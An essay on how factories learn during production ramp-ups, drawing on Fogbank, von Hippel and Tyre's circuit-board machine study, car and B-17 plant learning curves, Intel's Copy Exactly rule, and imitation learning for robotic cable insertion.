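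Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts, from an article in a Los Alamos journal, that the new product was purer than the original and lacked enough of an impurity that the material needed to work. The original makers had not known the impurity was necessary, so they had never specified or controlled it, and the cleaning in the new plant removed too much of it. Once the engineers understood this, they revised the process to keep the impurity in.

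GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late. The impurity was only part of the cause. The new plant opened about a year behind schedule, which left half the planned time for trial runs, and the agency did less work in the pilot plant than it had intended. GAO blames the delay mainly on poor management of a risk that the agency had identified at the start.

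The agency denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In its answers in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributes the trouble to rebuilding a complex process from scratch without the people who first built it. GAO's account and the agency's differ on how much knowledge was lost. This difference matters little for the impurity, because it would have been missing from even a perfect set of the original records and from interviews with every retired worker.

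While the old plant was running, the need for the impurity was an unrecognised dependence. An inspector who analysed the material at each stage and compared good batches with bad ones would have had a fair chance of finding it. That chance ended when the plant closed. Surviving samples might still have shown what was in the material, but not which ingredients a later step relied on. By 2000 the need for the impurity had in effect become an undiscovered fact, and the engineers had to make faulty batches to learn it. Dan Wang's worry about factory closures usually concerns skills that leave with the workers. Fogbank suggests that closures also lose facts that the workers never knew and that only the running plant could have shown.

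### Paint matching at Toyota

A single problem on an ordinary production line may involve all three classes of fact. A former Toyota production engineer has described one that came back with every new car model, because each model brought five or six new colour variants. Toyota defined the colours in Japan, but plants in other countries often bought their materials locally. Metal body panels and plastic bumpers could come out in slightly different shades even with identical paint. The difference was hard to see with the naked eye, but it failed the quality standard for a launch. Engineers therefore ran several rounds of trials, changing the pigments or process settings and repainting test parts until the colours matched.

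The engineers succeeded each time, but almost nobody pooled the results, which stayed in reports, spreadsheets, supplier emails and people's memories. Each launch had its own budget, and none included money for records that would help the next launch, so later teams repeated some of the work.

If an earlier team had already matched the same pigment on the same plastic, the answer was in somebody's spreadsheet and the new trial added nothing to what Toyota had, though it would have looked like any other experiment to the engineer running it. Other answers could have been worked out from existing results, but nobody had done so. Suppose one launch had recorded the colour shift with 2% of a pigment and another had recorded it with 4%. A third team that wanted 3% could perhaps have estimated the shift well enough to skip a round of trials, if somebody had put the two results together. A new pigment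 on a new local plastic might behave unlike anything in the files, and then the team would have had to paint a part and look at it.

The account is one person's recollection and gives no figures for how many trials were repeats. But it shows why we can't count undiscovered facts by counting experiments. A factory may run a trial because nobody has the answer, or because painting another bumper is quicker than asking around.

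### A veteran's hunch

Experienced engineers also have opinions about recipes that nobody has tried. A veteran might say that a new film will probably need a cooler furnace than the last one. That hunch is know-how, and the inspector would learn it by asking, but would still not know how the film will behave.

A veteran's hunch can still save many trials. Suppose that exactly one of 20 possible settings works, and that each trial tests one of them. Engineers who try them in random order will need 10.5 trials on average. If the veteran correctly narrows the choice to four, the average falls to 2.5. It can't fall below one if somebody has to check that the setting works.

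If a veteran had correctly predicted how the last fifty new recipes would turn out, a sensible manager might start to skip the check. By the standard of accuracy above, the veteran would be computing the answer from past experience, even without being able to show the working, so the answer would be an undrawn consequence of that experience. Most hunches are nowhere near that reliable, particularly about materials unlike any the veteran has handled. The relevant evidence is the veteran's record of predictions on new recipes, rather than long service on old ones.

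### Is measuring a plant an experiment?

The test treats a measurement in a working plant as a way of finding something that is already there. One could fairly object that this blurs the distinction between what a plant can already supply and what only a new experiment can. If nobody has ever put an oxygen meter in a certain reactor, the first reading is new to everyone. A scientist would call it data, and might well call taking it an experiment.

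The meter's reading is new, but the plant was already running and would have had the same oxygen in it without the meter. A trial of a new recipe creates a situation that did not exist before, and somebody has to wait for the result. In a chip fab with a cycle time of 60 days, an engineer can measure the temperature of a furnace this afternoon, but may wait two months to learn what a different temperature does to the finished chips. The distinction is meant to show which delays could be removed by better use of existing information, so it makes sense to draw the line between measuring a process and changing it.

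Even so, an inspector with full access can learn only so much by watching. If a furnace drifts between 895 and 905 degrees, the inspector can learn something about that range without an experiment, but nothing about 930. Observation can also mislead within the range. If the hotter furnaces are also the older ones, their bad wafers may be due to age. The inspector could look for an old furnace that runs cool, but if there isn't one, someone will have to turn one down. When nobody has recognised that a plant depends on some feature, measurements can show that the feature is present, but it may take a deliberate change to show that the plant needs it.

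This also weakens the case for calling the graphene result undiscovered. Before 2024 many laboratories were growing graphene, presumably with different amounts of oxygen in their reactors. An inspector who measured the oxygen in all of them and compared the graphene might have noticed that reactors with less oxygen grew better graphene. But the inspector could not have learned how a reactor behaves with almost no oxygen unless one of them already had that little. The objection is much weaker for ritonavir, because no inspector could have measured form 2 before it first crystallised.

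## What start-up problems in factories turned out to be about

Ritonavir and Fogbank became well known because they went so badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary start-up trouble. A better guide would list every problem with a new piece of equipment and note whether anybody already had the information to prevent it. The closest to this is von Hippel and Tyre's *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (1995), a study of two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories.

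### Two machines and 27 problems

Both machines help to attach chips to circuit boards, which workers had previously done by hand. The factory first puts a dot of solder paste, sometimes as small as a full stop, wherever one of a chip's metal legs will go. One machine, the profiler, scans the dots with a laser to check their position, size and shape. The other, the component placer, is a robot arm with a camera that sets each chip down so that every leg rests on a dot. An oven then melts the solder, which hardens as it cools and holds the chip in place.

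Separate teams developed the two machines, which were first installed in different factories. When the researchers arrived, the first profiler had been in use for 18 months and the first placer for two years. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), a second paper on the same problems, describes the interviews. For each machine, the researchers questioned the engineer responsible for its design and the technician who ran it, first separately and then together, and often had them check their logbooks.

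They counted a problem if it appeared after the machine reached the factory, was serious enough to be worth repairing, and had a known cause. They found 27 problems, 12 with the profiler and 15 with the placer. Five were no surprise. For example, the placer was supposed to handle every board without extra set-up, but the developers couldn't find a way to do this in time, so they and the users agreed to deal with it later. The other 22 surprised everyone. For instance, the placer couldn't pick up parts with tilted heat sinks because its designers hadn't known that such parts existed.

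For each surprise, the researchers used the diagnosis to identify what information would have let the designers avoid it. They then asked where that information had been during the design work.

| The information that would have prevented the problem | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| existed in the factory, but the designers did not have it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| was in the designers' hands, but they missed its relevance | 5 | 5 | 10 |
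| arose after installation, from people using the machine | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| arose after installation, from people changing other parts of the process | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

### Yellow boards, adhesive tape and a thinner film

The placer finds its position by looking for metal patterns on the circuit board. This worked in the laboratory with sample boards from the factory, which happened to be green, but sometimes failed in the factory on boards that were light yellow. Factory staff knew that their boards varied in colour but didn't know that this would matter to the designers, and the designers didn't think to ask about other colours.

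In another case, the designers knew all along that the placer would press chips onto solder paste, but they tested it with adhesive tape because using solder would have required the laboratory to comply with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, chips slid sideways as the arm pressed them down, because the dabs of paste were mound-shaped and firm enough to push a chip aside if its legs landed on the slopes.

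Some months after the profiler arrived, engineers working on another part of the process slightly thinned the solder mask, the plastic film on top of each board. They wanted flux, a substance that helps solder bond, to go on more evenly. The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable because more of its laser light was now passing through the film and bouncing off metal inside the board, so it sometimes recorded a buried layer as the surface.

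Users could also create a problem by wanting something new. Operators told the placer where to put each chip by typing in coordinates, and everyone had assumed that they would make corrections by retyping them. But operators needed to make corrections all the time, so they avoided the retyping by using an obscure command, several layers down in a menu, that shifted a chip by a set amount. Then they asked the designers for a more convenient version.

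### Interference finding

Factory staff were the first to notice all 22 surprises. Typically they told the developers that the machine stopped working under certain conditions and asked for a fix. Running the machine in the factory turns a hidden mismatch between the two into an obvious failure, a way of learning that von Hippel and Tyre call "interference finding."

They explain it with a comparison from the architect Christopher Alexander. To make a metal face perfectly flat, an engineer inks a flat steel block and rubs the face against it. The ink marks the high spots, and the engineer grinds these down and tries again until the two surfaces fit. The engineer doesn't have to guess beforehand where the high spots will be, just as nobody had to think of board colour for the yellow boards to fail.

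Most of the mismatches present at installation were found within a month, while users thought of improvements later. Von Hippel and Tyre therefore expect learning to be fast just after a change and slower afterwards. This timing probably doesn't apply to chipmaking. An operator can see a chip slide sideways as it happens, but a chip fab might not have finished its first wafers after a month.

### Sorting the surprises

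By the full-access test, five of the 22 surprises depended on existing information that the designers could have had by asking. Another ten followed from things the designers already knew, but they had not worked out the consequences. The remaining seven depended on facts that did not yet exist. Perfect foresight from existing information could therefore have caught at most 15 of the 22, or 68%.

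These categories are rougher than they look from the numbers. Asking about the yellow boards would have revealed only their colour, and someone would still have had to realise that the camera wouldn't work with it. With the tape, it isn't clear that anyone could have calculated whether a dab of paste would push a chip aside. An experiment with real paste would have been simpler. If other problems in that group also needed a trial, the share that reasoning alone could have caught is below 68%.

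The thinner film is a reason to think the share could be higher. Nobody could have known about the film when the profiler was being designed. But once engineers proposed it, someone who knew how the profiler found the surface might well have predicted the trouble from what was already known. If the other problem caused by a change elsewhere in the process was similar, checking each change in advance would have raised the total to 17 of 22, or 77%.

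The last five problems came from what users learned and wanted. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast this with the first supersonic aircraft, whose engineers didn't know what stresses it would meet but could rely on those stresses not changing while they worked on the design. Designers can't rely on users' needs staying the same when the users are solving problems of their own. More laboratory experiments would have helped little, since the operators discovered what they wanted only by working with the machine.

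### How far the 68% can be trusted

The 22 cases come from two machines at one firm, so they are not a random sample of start-up surprises. Even if they were, with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 84%.

The study also left out undiagnosed problems. This probably makes existing information look more useful than it was, since a fault that is still unexplained after a year seems more likely to involve something nobody knows. Hindsight may have the same effect, because once engineers know that paste made the chips slide, it is easy to feel that they should have predicted it.

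The figures also count every problem equally, however much delay it caused. A yellow board and a baffling measurement error have the same weight, though one may have taken an afternoon to solve and the other months.

The study's biggest limitation as a guide to chipmaking or drugmaking is that both machines handled parts. People at the factory already knew how to solder chips to boards, and the machines automated steps in a process that worked. None of the problems that von Hippel and Tyre describe in detail involved a material behaving in a way nobody had seen before, as ritonavir did. A new chemical process could well have a larger share of undiscovered facts, but this study offers no way to estimate it.

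### Why the designers missed what they knew

The designers were not necessarily careless about the ten problems for which they had the information. Von Hippel and Tyre warn that a circuit board has many properties besides colour, including weight, flexibility, chemical composition and resonant frequency. Any of these might interfere with some part of a new machine, and there may be too many possibilities to check.

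Which properties matter also depends on the design. Board colour didn't matter until the engineers decided to use a camera, and yellow was a problem only because the camera and lighting they chose couldn't distinguish metal from a yellow background. Engineers often change the design during development, so a list of properties to check would keep going out of date.

Suppose a machine has 100 relevant features and a factory has 100 relevant properties. That makes 10,000 possible pairs. The slipping chips involved at least three things: the shape of the paste, its firmness and where the legs landed. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three items from those 200. Software could check the pairs quickly, and perhaps the triples too, but someone would first have to think of including items such as board colour in the list.

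Von Hippel and Tyre suggest that a firm can catch more problems early by making its laboratory more like the factory, searching systematically for possible causes of failure, or hiring engineers who have seen similar products fail. It can also build in safety margins or use parts that have already worked in the field. These measures cost money, so they expect designers to do more where failure is very costly, as in a nuclear power plant. The firm that developed the placer saved the cost of handling solder in the laboratory, and found out about the slipping chips only in the factory.

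Manufacturers often record past failures in tables of what can go wrong at each step and why, but they usually draw up these tables separately for each production line. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) uses language models to help transfer their contents between lines. It notes that local names for failures and unstated expert knowledge hide patterns that the lines share.

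### Why engineers had to go and look

Finding the cause of a problem usually required travel between the laboratory and the factory. Tyre and von Hippel counted 61 such trips over the 27 problems, even though each took two to three hours of driving. In all but two cases, the engineer had to look at something directly to understand the problem. Engineers and technicians repeatedly told the researchers that "you just had to be there".

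On 87% of the visits, to either place, the engineers mainly observed or experimented. Solving problems in conversation with the machines' users was significant in only 13%, though the users often helped in other ways, for example by making test parts.

In one case the placer was gradually drifting out of position. From the users' descriptions over the phone, the engineer concluded that they were programming it wrongly, though they kept assuring him that they weren't. When he finally visited, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. Anyone in the factory could have checked the screws, but he had no reason to ask because he had sealed them with thread-locking glue and assumed they were secure. He said the problem was "what constitutes data", not whether the data exists. The users may have seen the loose screws without realising that they mattered.

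Under the full-access test, the loose screws were existing information, and finding them required no experiment. Today a video call might be enough to find them, if somebody pointed the camera at the right spot.

One visit to the factory was not always enough to find the cause of a problem. When the profiler's readings drifted, the cause was a worn coupling that had been inside the machine all along. The engineer knew how to take the machine apart and recognise wear, but she thought of looking there only after two rounds of factory tests, each followed by laboratory analysis. Including the trips to design and fit a better coupling, the case took seven moves between the laboratory and the factory.

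The 87% includes both visits to look at something and visits to run tests, so we can't tell from it how often the engineers could have managed without experiments. Looking and testing are also hard to separate, as the worn coupling shows. An inspector who opened up the whole machine would have found the wear, but an engineer with limited time could use tests to decide what to open.

### Later studies

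Few later studies have sorted launch problems by whether the information already existed. Surbier, Alpan and Blanco (2009), in *Identification of problem types during production ramp-up*, grouped the problems of one product transfer into characteristic types. Fjällström, Säfsten and colleagues (2009), in *Information enabling production ramp-up*, came closer by asking what information people had used to deal with 30 critical events during a ramp-up at a Swedish automotive company. For every category of event, the preferred source was "other people". This is weak evidence that many of the answers were know-how, since people may ask a colleague first whether or not the colleague knows.

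Research suggests that both existing knowledge and testing help prevent launch problems. *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving* (Thomke and Fujimoto, 1998) proposes finding problems sooner by passing on more knowledge from earlier projects and making better use of advanced technologies and methods. *Start of Production in Low-Volume Manufacturing Industries* finds that having too few chances to test and refine the product is a main source of trouble, and that experience with similar products partly makes up for it.

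The largest comparable counts come from weapons tests, not factories. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons by typical users, has reported which problems those tests found and which were already known. For the 2016 fiscal year, its *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* lists 179 significant problems, of which 130 were already known. Some programmes had a fix but hadn't finished installing it, and others had tried and failed to solve the problem, so better foresight would have done little for them.

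Of the 49 new problems, DOT&E judged that 35, or 71%, should have come up in earlier testing because they didn't require realistic conditions. Two years before, it had judged the same of 16 of 27 new problems, or 59%. These shares are similar to the 68% for the circuit-board machines, but they measure something different because they count problems that an earlier physical test could have exposed. Those may include problems caused by facts nobody had yet discovered, as well as problems that people could have worked out from what they already knew.

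One problem in the 2015 review does look like something people could have worked out from facts they already had. Crews of a Marine Corps helicopter sometimes had to switch a missile-defence system off and on again to clear a fault, which could leave them at risk for an extended time during a mission. The technical manuals listed the time for each step, but according to DOT&E, what the combined times could mean in combat became clear only in a realistic test.

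## Whether a ramp's gains stay with the workers or with the plant

Von Hippel and Tyre could sort their 22 start-up problems because engineers had diagnosed every one. Few plants keep such a list, but all plants have worker turnover, and changes in the amount of scrap as workers come and go are a clue to what the plant has learned.

If a ramp mainly builds skill in people, new workers should make a lot of scrap even in a plant that ran well the week before, while a copied plant should do well from the start if it opens with trained staff. If a ramp mainly uncovers facts about the process, engineers can put those facts into the recipe and the machines. The gains should then survive a change of staff, and a new process should start badly even with veteran workers.

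Knowing whether the gains stay with the workers or with the plant rules out some explanations of where they came from, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose a worker learns to tilt a bolt slightly so that it doesn't jam, and an engineer notices and adds a guide that tilts it for everyone. The gain now survives the worker's departure, even though it began as a knack. Veterans may also start badly on a new process just because their hands need practice with new movements.

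### A year at a car plant

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) covers one model year at a major carmaker's assembly plant. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and moved the workers into teams, so nearly everyone was doing something new. The plant's software logged problems at several hundred operations on each of about 190,000 cars.

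In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. The decline fits the same kind of curve that Wright drew for aircraft:

D = A·E^(−0.3)

Here D is defects per car, E is the number of cars built so far and A is a constant. Each tenfold increase in E multiplies D by 10^(−0.3), or 0.50, which halves the defects per car. Over the first eight weeks, E grew about a hundredfold. By the formula, that should have cut defects per car to a quarter, from 70 to about 18, which is close to what the plant recorded.

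Inspectors also checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day, looking at everything from the headlights to the gap beside the hood, and the faults they found fell by about 70% as well. This suggests that the count didn't drop simply because workers got tired of logging problems. The most serious faults declined fastest, a sign that people were choosing what to fix.

A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new to the line, and they trained for one week by watching the first shift at the stations they would work. Their defect rate started slightly below the first shift's, and over the year they averaged 5 to 10% fewer defects. If the first shift's defects had fallen because its workers had gained practice, the second shift's rate should have started far higher.

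Defects were also concentrated at particular stations, regardless of who was working there. A fifth of the stations produced more than 80% of the defects, and a station with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other shift in the same week. This suggests a fault in a tool or a design rather than in a person, although, as Levitt and colleagues acknowledge, a poor batch of parts would produce the same pattern.

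### Did the first shift teach the second?

Levitt and colleagues can't completely rule out that the first shift told the second what it had learned, but they give two reasons to doubt it. The newcomers would have had to absorb in one week what the plant had taken far longer to learn, and even perfect teaching should have made them only as good as their teachers.

Neither reply is decisive. A week is enough to pass on know-how that people can put into words, and a worker who has seen which clip to press first doesn't need two months to repeat it. The first shift's defects ran about 15% above their expected level during the three weeks when the second shift was building up, so managers may have moved people and attention to the newcomers. That would have made the second shift look better at the start, but it can't explain a lead that lasted most of the year.

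A cleaner test would remove the experienced workers, and the closest the data come to that is absences. Ten per cent more absences in a department was associated with about 1.5% more defects, and holding absences to a low level all year would have cut defects by only about 1%. But absences remove only a few people at a time, and these workers rotated through one another's tasks, so somebody nearby usually knew the job. The plant evidently didn't depend on particular individuals, though it might still have depended on having an experienced crew.

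In the published version of their study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) conclude that most of the knowledge did not stay with the workers, although they were an important conduit for it. That sounds right for a plant whose team leaders had the job of gathering information. Workers noticed many of the problems, even if the resulting improvements stayed with the plant. For example, a worker might notice that a panel won't sit flat and tell the team leader, who passes this on to somebody who can alter the fixture.

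### New models, experienced workers

During the year, the plant added two more versions of the car, which shared the original's platform but needed different parts and assembly procedures. By the time Model 2 arrived, 17 weeks after Model 1, Model 1's defect rate had dropped by 85%. Model 2's defect rate started lower than Model 1's had, but well above Model 1's current rate, which it took four weeks to reach.

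Model 3 arrived 13 weeks later, and its defect rate never fell to the level of the other two models. In the last 12 weeks of the year it averaged about 16 defects per car, while the others averaged about 8. Model 1's defects also rose by almost 30% when Model 3 launched. Model 3 was a specialised version of Model 1, and Levitt and colleagues suggest that solving Model 3's problems drew resources away from Model 1.

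An experienced workforce started badly again on each new car, as one would expect if much of what the plant had learned was specific to one car. Some general skill carried over, because Model 2 didn't start as badly as Model 1. But the plant didn't necessarily need new experiments to learn the facts specific to each car. In an assembly plant, many of them are probably things somebody could have spotted on the drawings, such as a bracket that blocks a wrench.

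### The bomber plant changes its crew

Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle comes closer to the clean test, because the craftsmen who built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors during the war. According to Mishina, Boeing increased its direct workers from about 10,000 to 21,000 in the six months from August 1941, then lowered its hiring standards as labour ran short. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. Many of the workers who set the plant's records that year had worked in a factory for only a year or two, yet they built each airframe with about a tenth of the labour the first ones took.

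Mishina looks for the explanation in the flow of work. An airframe spent an average of 1.48 months in the plant in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944. Templates and clearer procedures helped more parts fit the first time, which mattered because assembly took about 80% of the labour and much of that was rework. Boeing also split the airframe into more, smaller subassemblies so more people could work on a plane at once without getting in each other's way. It had equipped the plant to build 75 bombers a month and eventually built almost five times as many there.

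Mishina credits the gains to the managers who ran purchasing and production control. The gains did not come from the riveters' manual skill or require new facts about aluminium. Production planning and control alone grew from 200 people in 1939 to nearly 3,000 in 1945, though some of the 1945 staff worked on the newer B-29.

That complicates the inference for the car plant too. At both plants the gains lasted when newcomers joined the line, but the managers and engineers behind the line did not all leave at once. Some of the knowledge that seems to belong to the plant may have been in their heads. Fogbank is closer to a case where everybody left.

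Hours per airframe went back up when Boeing cut B-17 production to make room for the B-29. By December 1944 they were about 39% above their August low, although the total number built was still growing. In Mishina's regressions, the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far predicts hours better than the total built, which adds almost nothing once both are included. Mishina interprets this to mean that a plant learns when it stretches to do something new, and learns little from repetition. The cutback months are weak evidence for this, because the B-29 conversion itself could have caused some of the rise in hours.

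A company can store knowledge in its machines only after somebody has worked out what the machines should do. Ford tried to do this in advance at Willow Run, its B-24 bomber plant, which it built around permanent steel dies and heavy fixtures so that the tooling would determine how the plane was made. The plant was very efficient once it ran, but Ford spent so long sorting out minute technical details that the war ended before the plant reached full capacity.

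### Chips, chemicals and paid research

Car and bomber plants mostly assemble finished parts. The evidence suggests that engineers play a larger role in plants that have to control how a material behaves. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the chip industry's yield curve to deliberate engineering work, and Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) describe the same research in more detail in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*. Firms improved faster if they assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. These efforts reduced "parametric" defects, which occur when a step falls outside its physical tolerances and are a more serious problem in new processes.

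Introducing a new process also slowed the improvement of older ones in the same fab, because it took engineers away from them. This suggests that the improvement depended on the engineers' work, and not only on what operators learned from handling wafers.

Some of this learning is lost when a process moves into manufacturing. Hatch and Mowery found that moves went better when the two facilities had identical equipment, and when they were on the same site. Machines of the same model share quirks that nobody has noticed but the process may depend on, and a shared site lets engineers ask each other questions in person. So a move probably loses both the effects of those quirks and some of the engineers' know-how. However, firms that duplicate their equipment may also be better run in other ways, and large differences between firms remained after the statistical model accounted for these practices.

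Appleyard and colleagues compare two chipmakers under invented names. Supreme Technologies tried to introduce a memory process in which about 90% of more than a hundred steps were new, when 50 to 55% was typical. Although the company was established and had just studied its own earlier transfers, it needed three years instead of the planned two to get the process working in its development fab. Multiplex Electronics aimed to keep at least 70% of the steps from one generation to the next. It developed each process in a factory large enough to go straight into volume production, and brought in engineers from the next factory for six months to a year before handing the process over.

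Supreme's delay had other causes. Its staff were still debating the size of the basic memory cell when the transfer began, and it switched the destination to a fab that used wafers of a different diameter. Still, processes with a larger share of new steps generally took longer to develop, and experience doesn't seem to have eliminated the problems that came with new steps. One manager said of modules, which are groups of related steps, "Every new module will have at least one major problem to solve."

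In chemicals, the usual learning curve may not show learning from production at all. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. Costs tracked production experience most closely for products targeted by specific projects, particularly process research. But production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed that research.

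Their explanation is that a chemical that has sold well is likely to keep selling, and a company will pay for research on a process it expects to use a lot. High past output and falling costs then go together even if nobody on the shop floor has learned anything. This is a serious problem for reading a learning curve as a record of workers' practice. The explanation doesn't establish how much of the research produced facts that were new to the world and how much only caught up with competitors.

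Where research helps depends on how well people understand the process. *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (Pisano, 1994) studied 23 projects to develop drug manufacturing processes. For drugs made by conventional chemistry, teams that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner. In biotechnology, where people often described production as more of an art than a science, the extra laboratory work didn't seem to save time.

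Pisano argues that strong theory allows "learning before doing". A chemist who understands a reaction can learn in a flask most of what will happen in a factory tank. With a biological process, a result from the flask may not hold in the tank, so somebody has to run the tank to find out. With only 23 projects split into two groups, the comparison could easily miss a real effect in one of them, and it describes biotechnology as it was more than thirty years ago. But it suggests that learning facts only a full-scale plant can supply takes up more of a ramp where the science is weak.

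### Why Intel copied the pipes

Under its "Copy Exactly!" rule, Intel copied even the lengths of pipes and the placement of equipment, because it did not fully understand the process. The economist David Mowery pointed out at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that the rule makes sense only if engineers don't know which details of a working process matter. If they did, they could copy those and improve the rest. Mowery called the practice a remarkable example of "pre-scientific problem solving" in an advanced industry.

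Intel learned the value of copying from a ramp that went badly. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998), an Intel engineer, concludes from the company's 1-micron process that uncontrolled engineering changes can limit output during a transfer. Terwiesch and Xu compare that ramp, Intel's last without the copying rule, with the later 0.5-micron ramp. Yields dropped when the 1-micron process moved into the factory, while the factory's yields for the 0.5-micron process continued along the development line's curve. These were different technologies some years apart, so Intel may also have improved in other ways in between.

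Terwiesch and Xu also work out when copying is worth the cost of using older machines. In their model, a plant's knowledge of its current process is

K = K₀ + a·L − b·C

where K₀ is what the plant knows at the start, L is the total effort it has put into learning, and C is the total change it has made to the recipe. The constant a measures how fast effort pays off, and b how much each change disrupts. Yield rises with K, while a better recipe lowers costs in the long run. The model favours postponing changes, even free ones, if the plant starts out knowing little, the process is hard to learn and the product will sell for only a short time. The Intel Foundation partly funded the work, and most of Intel's competitors did not adopt the rule.

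The rule doesn't imply that every pipe matters. In an invented example, a new factory differs from the old one in 200 details, and each has a 1% chance of spoiling the yield. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

Only two of the 200 would be expected to matter, but finding those two could take many trials, each as long as the cycle time. Copying all 200 may well be cheaper.

No worker knows about those two details, so training new staff wouldn't pass them on, but copying the plant would. Even so, a plant in a different place can't match the original in every detail. Multiplex Electronics had to allow some variation in its settings because its fabs were at different altitudes and temperatures.

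### Copies, new processes and crafts

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and many others, recently copied a 4-nanometre process from Taiwan to a new site in Arizona. In October 2024 the head of its American business reportedly said that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first fab is now increasing production and contributing to profits after five years of construction at the site. By December 2026 the site was supplying Apple with chips at a rate of 100 million a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

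The yield figure comes from the company itself and dates from when output was small, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each plant must learn a process from scratch. The Arizona plant was delayed partly by a lack of more ordinary know-how. In 2023 TSMC postponed production there, blaming a shortage of workers skilled at installing its equipment, and sent some over from Taiwan. A plant that copies an existing one therefore seems to need mostly existing knowledge, which is held in people's heads and in the details of the old plant.

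Intel had no finished plant to copy when it began its 18A process, which combined a new type of transistor with power wiring on the back of the chip. Yields were poor at first, even though Intel had decades of experience and had invented the copying rule. Differences between the companies could explain some of the contrast with TSMC's Arizona plant. But TSMC also had to go through a ramp when its 4-nanometre process was new, and the Arizona plant used the results of those earlier trials in Taiwan. Together with Supreme's 90% of new steps, 18A suggests that finding out how the process behaves takes up more of a new chip ramp than training people does. How many of those results could have been computed beforehand is a separate question.

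China's effort to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine doesn't fit neatly under either unwritten know-how or facts that only new experiments can supply. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. Nearly everything the team needs to know could be found at ASML and its suppliers, but the team doesn't have full access to them. The former ASML engineers bring what they know, but they are unlikely to know how every supplier makes every part. The team has to find out the rest by experiment, much as if nobody had ever known it, although knowing that the machine can work must help.

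Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that a commercial aircraft maker's costs did not simply fall as it built more planes, and that its production experience lost value over time. Building aircraft takes a lot of skilled hand labour, so departing workers could explain this loss. But forgetting has other possible causes. Mishina cites a study of wartime shipyards in which only about 3% of the knowledge gained in production remained a year later, and labour turnover explained little of the loss.

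Small cases such as the sapphire measurements, where the Glasgow group got its first high reading with Checkhov working beside them, are better evidence that craft stays with people. Know-how probably matters most in work like that, where the result depends on a manual skill an expert already has. Such work is a poor model for a plant like Boeing's, which reached its peak after most of its craftsmen had left the line.

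## Whether AI can absorb what skilled workers know

Some know-how does stay with people, like Checkhov's feel for the right amount of grease. A factory that needs more of it must train more people or get a machine to do the work. For decades a machine often couldn't, because programmers had to write rules for each task, and for many tasks nobody could tell them the rules. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". It helps explain why computers took over much more bookkeeping than cleaning.

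Machine learning seemed to remove the obstacle, because a system can learn a rule from examples without anyone having to state it. The technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2018) wrote that AI had got around Polanyi's paradox this way. Phones, for instance, can now recognise faces, which Polanyi gave as an example of something people can do but cannot fully explain.

In a factory, the argument is that skilled workers' know-how shows in what they do. If sensors record workers' actions and what they are responding to, a model trained on enough of these recordings will learn to do the same, even though nobody has put the skill into words. Recent experiments support this argument well for some handling jobs, but there is much less evidence about the judgement needed to set up a job or diagnose a fault.

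### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, a machine learns to choose actions from an expert's example. The main objective, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), is to replicate the expert's behaviour.

The Korean robot maker Neuromeka used it to automate a job on an electric-motor line at its factory in Pohang. Machines already did most of the other work on the line, but a worker still pushed three cables into holes in a circuit board, with 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare, and soldered them. Cables bend differently every time, so a robot that replays a fixed movement will often miss the holes.

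Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe how the company did it. People first demonstrated the cable insertion 180 times, which took 19 minutes in total. Each recording pairs the images from two cameras with the movement that went with them. The engineers then trained a model to predict the movement from the images. In the simplest version of this training, software adjusts the model to make the average squared error as small as possible:

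(1/n) · Σ (f(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, aᵢ is what the person did, f(sᵢ) is what the model would have done, and n is the number of recorded moments.

Next, the engineers let the robot try the job. When it failed, someone demonstrated the right movement from the position where it had failed, and the engineers added the demonstration to the training data. Cable insertion needed only five of these corrections, which lasted 16 seconds in total, and soldering needed 14 corrections.

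Those few seconds probably mattered a lot. Skilled workers rarely go wrong, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. A model that drifts slightly off course faces a scene that nobody demonstrated, which makes another error more likely. In the worst case, the model has a small chance ε of slipping at each step, and after one slip it gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then about

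ε·T²/2

as long as ε·T is small. With a 0.1% chance of slipping and 100 steps, that is about five wrong steps. A model that recovered immediately would average only 0.1. Doubling the length of the job quadruples the errors of the model that can't recover, but only doubles those of the model that can.

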